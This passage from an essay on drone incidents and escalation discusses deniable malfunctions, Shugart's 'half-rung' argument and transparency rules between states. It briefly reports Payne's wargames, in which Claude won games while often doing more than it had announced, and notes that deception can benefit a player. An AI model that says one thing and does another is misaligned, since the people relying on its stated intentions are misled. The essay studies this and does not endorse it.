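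Ambiguity can also help both sides back down. If a drone fires on a ship, its owner can blame a malfunction, and the other government can accept the excuse without looking weak. The owner could not use this excuse if a light had shown that a person was in control. Shugart also suggests that unmanned systems can act as a "half-rung" on the ladder of escalation, because a state can risk or destroy one without killing anyone. He would therefore let either side suspend most of the rules at any time, and accepts that both might do so in a serious crisis. The rules would then be useful mainly in calmer periods, when they could prevent the incidents that start a crisis.

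Payne's games give some support to both views. Gemini, the least predictable model, won only four of its 12 games against the others. But Claude won all six games it played without a deadline, although it often did more than it had announced. Deception can evidently benefit a player who uses it well, even if it makes the crisis more dangerous for both sides.

States might therefore agree to be clear about some things and vague about others. For instance, they could reveal when a boat has lost contact with its operators without saying what they would do if someone sank it. But a government would be tempted to send a boat into a rival's waters and falsely claim to have lost control of it. The rival could check part of the claim by watching the boat, since one that had lost all control should not be able to steer around rocks on its way to a naval base.
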